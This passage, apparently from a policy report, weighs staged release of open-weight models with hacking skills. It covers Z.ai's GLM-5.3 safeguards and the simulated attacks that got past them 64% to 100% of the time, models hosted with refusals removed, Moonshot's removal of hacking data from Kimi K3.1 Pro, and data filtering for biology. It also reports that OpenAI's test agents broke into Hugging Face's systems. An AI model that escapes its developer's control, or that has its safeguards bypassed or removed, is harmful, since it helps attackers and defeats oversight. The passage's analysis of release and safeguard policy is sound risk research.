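According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights appeared on 25 August, just over four and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced. That falls within AISI's range, although AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. One case is weak confirmation, but it is better evidence for planning a release stage than the voice systems, which outsiders rebuilt under very different conditions.

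It is less clear how well defenders used those 140 days. Fasano and colleagues count the vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners found, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. In April, Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase. Such attacks would hurt organisations that update slowly, however long Anthropic withheld the model.

### Z.ai's two-week stage

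Z.ai is one of the few open-weight developers to have delayed a release for safety reasons. It said it would publish GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after the announcement, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Selected partners had access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

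Z.ai added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. Of these measures, only the training is built into the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

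The safeguards released with the weights seem to have been weak. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, attackers using simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this result. CAISI has no such interest, and its findings for the earlier GLM-5.2 were mixed. That model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions, even when the testers used publicly known tricks, but it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it that had no obviously criminal purpose.

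Gizmodo reports that in September, the month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, a California start-up was offering a version without many of the usual safeguards. The lag was at most about five weeks, similar to the time it took people to remove the filters from Roop and Stable Diffusion. The start-up markets the product as a security-testing tool, and some of its customers surely use it for that.

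Many other modified language models were already available. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face removed one that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that the number of models altered with one popular technique grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026.

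These counts are weak evidence of danger. Many of the models are probably small or old, and removing refusals does not give a model new skills. The counts may also miss models with uninformative tags, since *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study, had already collected 8,608 repositories of altered language models from the same host. But the counts do show that a developer of open weights should expect a version without refusals to appear, and should test such a version before deciding to publish. CAISI tested models with their built-in refusals in place, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

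### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If refusals will not last, a developer can try to release a model that never learned the dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose as training continued. It traced the rise to security material in two later stages of training and removed that material, while keeping ordinary programming tasks.

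Moonshot then did something that none of the ten video developers in Kamachee and colleagues' study reported. It measured the model with and without the safeguard, on an internal test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
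| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

Removing hacking skills took away 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new model would have gained over K3, or about a sixth (figures from Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released model was still far better at hacking than K3.

A patient user would lose even less. Each model had three attempts at a task. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, three more attempts would square the share of unsolved tasks:

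without the removal: 1 − 0.095² ≈ 99.1%

as released: 1 − 0.19² ≈ 96.4%

The difference would shrink from 9.5 points to under 3. Both figures are probably too high, because real tasks vary in difficulty and more attempts won't help with a task the model can't do. But the comparison shows why a score based on a few attempts can make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised to release the weights by 4 November, 12 days after launch, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms they were out by 5 November. The delay gave little protection against hacking, because DeepSeek's open model was already slightly better at it by Moonshot's own figures.

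According to Maier, Moonshot justified the release by saying that it does not want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and it argued that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule gives defenders some notice, but it does not limit how capable Moonshot's published models may become. The permitted level rises as fast as closed models improve, and the same moving baseline complicates estimates of marginal risk.

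A more thorough version of the same idea produced better results in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,500 books. Protections added after training failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities from the filtering.

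This is much more encouraging than the results from filtered image models, where brief fine-tuning restored the missing capability. One likely reason is that an image model can combine two ordinary subjects into a forbidden one, while specialised biology consists of many separate facts that a model can't infer from the rest of its training. An attacker who has to gather 2,500 books' worth of dangerous text has also done much of the work without the model.

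Hacking is probably closer to the image case, because a model that can write and repair complicated programs already has much of the skill needed to break them. Moonshot also started filtering late, since K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which had already been trained on its original data. Filtering from the beginning might remove more, but nobody has shown that a model can be excellent at programming and still be bad at writing exploits.

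O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might infer more of the missing information.

### Hardware, skill and the power to patch

The face-swap, voice and image releases are a good guide to how people copy and alter weights, but they are less useful for predicting how soon harm will follow when the model is much larger and causing harm takes more skill.

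Hardware is the most obvious difference. Within weeks of becoming available, DreamBooth needed only 8 GB of graphics memory. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 753 GB, which would fill at least 32 consumer cards with 24 GB each. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1,400 GB even at half a byte each. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud.

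But users can rent such chips too. AISI estimates that one long attack run with GLM-5.2, using 100 million tokens, costs $46 at the developer's advertised price, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it matched. Hardware therefore stops very few people who have a little money. Most of them do depend on a cloud company, however, which could screen them in a way that home users of Stable Diffusion never faced. This safeguard may weaken as developers release smaller models, such as the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights Z.ai has published.

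The skill needed to cause a harm matters more. Someone who wants a sexual fake of a colleague needs only one picture, and a crude one will do. A criminal who wants to rob a company has to get into its network, avoid notice, reach something valuable and turn it into money, and the attempt can fail at any point. On AISI's 32-step range, GLM-5.2 progressed quickly to step 11 and then stalled, even though the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The lag before harm should therefore be longer for hacking than it was for sexual fakes, which first appeared about a week after Stable Diffusion's research stage began.

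That lag could shrink if packagers turn models into easy-to-use hacking tools, as nudify apps did with image models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 was already making advanced attacks cheaper and more accessible.

How much it helps to delay a model's release depends on whether anyone can patch the weakness the model would exploit. When a company fixes a browser flaw, everyone who installs the update is safe from that flaw, whichever model an attacker uses. No comparable fix can stop image models from working on photographs of a woman's face. Delaying Stable Diffusion's release by another four months would have given platforms and police some time to prepare, but every photograph already online would have remained just as usable.

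Voice fraud lies in between. A bank can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and a family can agree on a password for emergencies. These precautions work against every cloning program, but millions of people would have to act separately, so a few months' delay would protect only some of them.

Biology is harder still, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than 4 to 7 months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. A short staged release would do very little to reduce the risk from an ability like this, and a developer would do better to filter the training data or keep the weights private.

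### Arguments over delay

Supporters of staged release can point to Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the weights private and gave defenders access, and more than four months passed before anyone could download a comparable model. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the same tool on the day the first Glasswing partner began looking for flaws.

Sceptics reply that the danger was exaggerated. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that many people could already find the same flaws without such a model. According to the research group Epoch AI, some also point out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

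GLM-5.3 is a better test of the sceptics' view than GPT-5.5, because its developer can't supervise the people who downloaded it. In early October, more than a month after the weights came out, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models (summarised in Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3*). The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But six weeks is a short time to plan and carry out a serious attack, and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. Axios reported in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but it didn't say which model the agents ran on.

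A test of another open model also suggests that predictions of immediate disaster were premature. In July, American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, and it never managed to run arbitrary code, the most severe result. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 flaws. Moonshot's next model, released about three months later, solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own exploit test, up from K3's 33.3%. That test isn't comparable to ExploitBench, but the increase is large enough that a reassuring result for one open model should not be assumed to hold for the next.

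The objection that staging favours large organisations is stronger. A company that isn't a Glasswing partner has to defend itself without the best tool, and volunteers who maintain free software are the least likely to be invited. Z.ai made this argument for open release and offered to scan free software projects for flaws. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models blocked its requests.

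That incident is also evidence against relying on closed development alone. The company had not released the agents, and withholding a model from the public does not protect outsiders if the developer loses control of it during testing.

API access could partly answer the objection. Anthropic or Z.ai could admit thousands of small software projects to a release stage without giving anyone the weights, though each addition makes it more likely that a malicious user gets in. One such user would not end the stage for everyone else the way the leak of Stable Diffusion's weights did.

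The shortest stages are the hardest to justify. GLM-5.3's stage lasted about 11 days and ended three days before Z.ai's own deadline, and Anthropic's testers still found the safeguards easy to bypass. Two weeks may be enough to discover such a problem, but it is hardly enough to retrain and retest a model with 753 billion parameters. Very few software companies can fix a serious flaw and update most of their customers' machines in that time either.

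A developer could instead tie the end of the stage to a result. Larkfield might publish its coding model once 90% of the serious flaws it found had a fix that most users had installed, and review the decision if a comparable model became available first. It would also have to say in advance what would make it keep the weights private. Without such a condition, the early testers' findings could affect when the weights are released but not whether they are.
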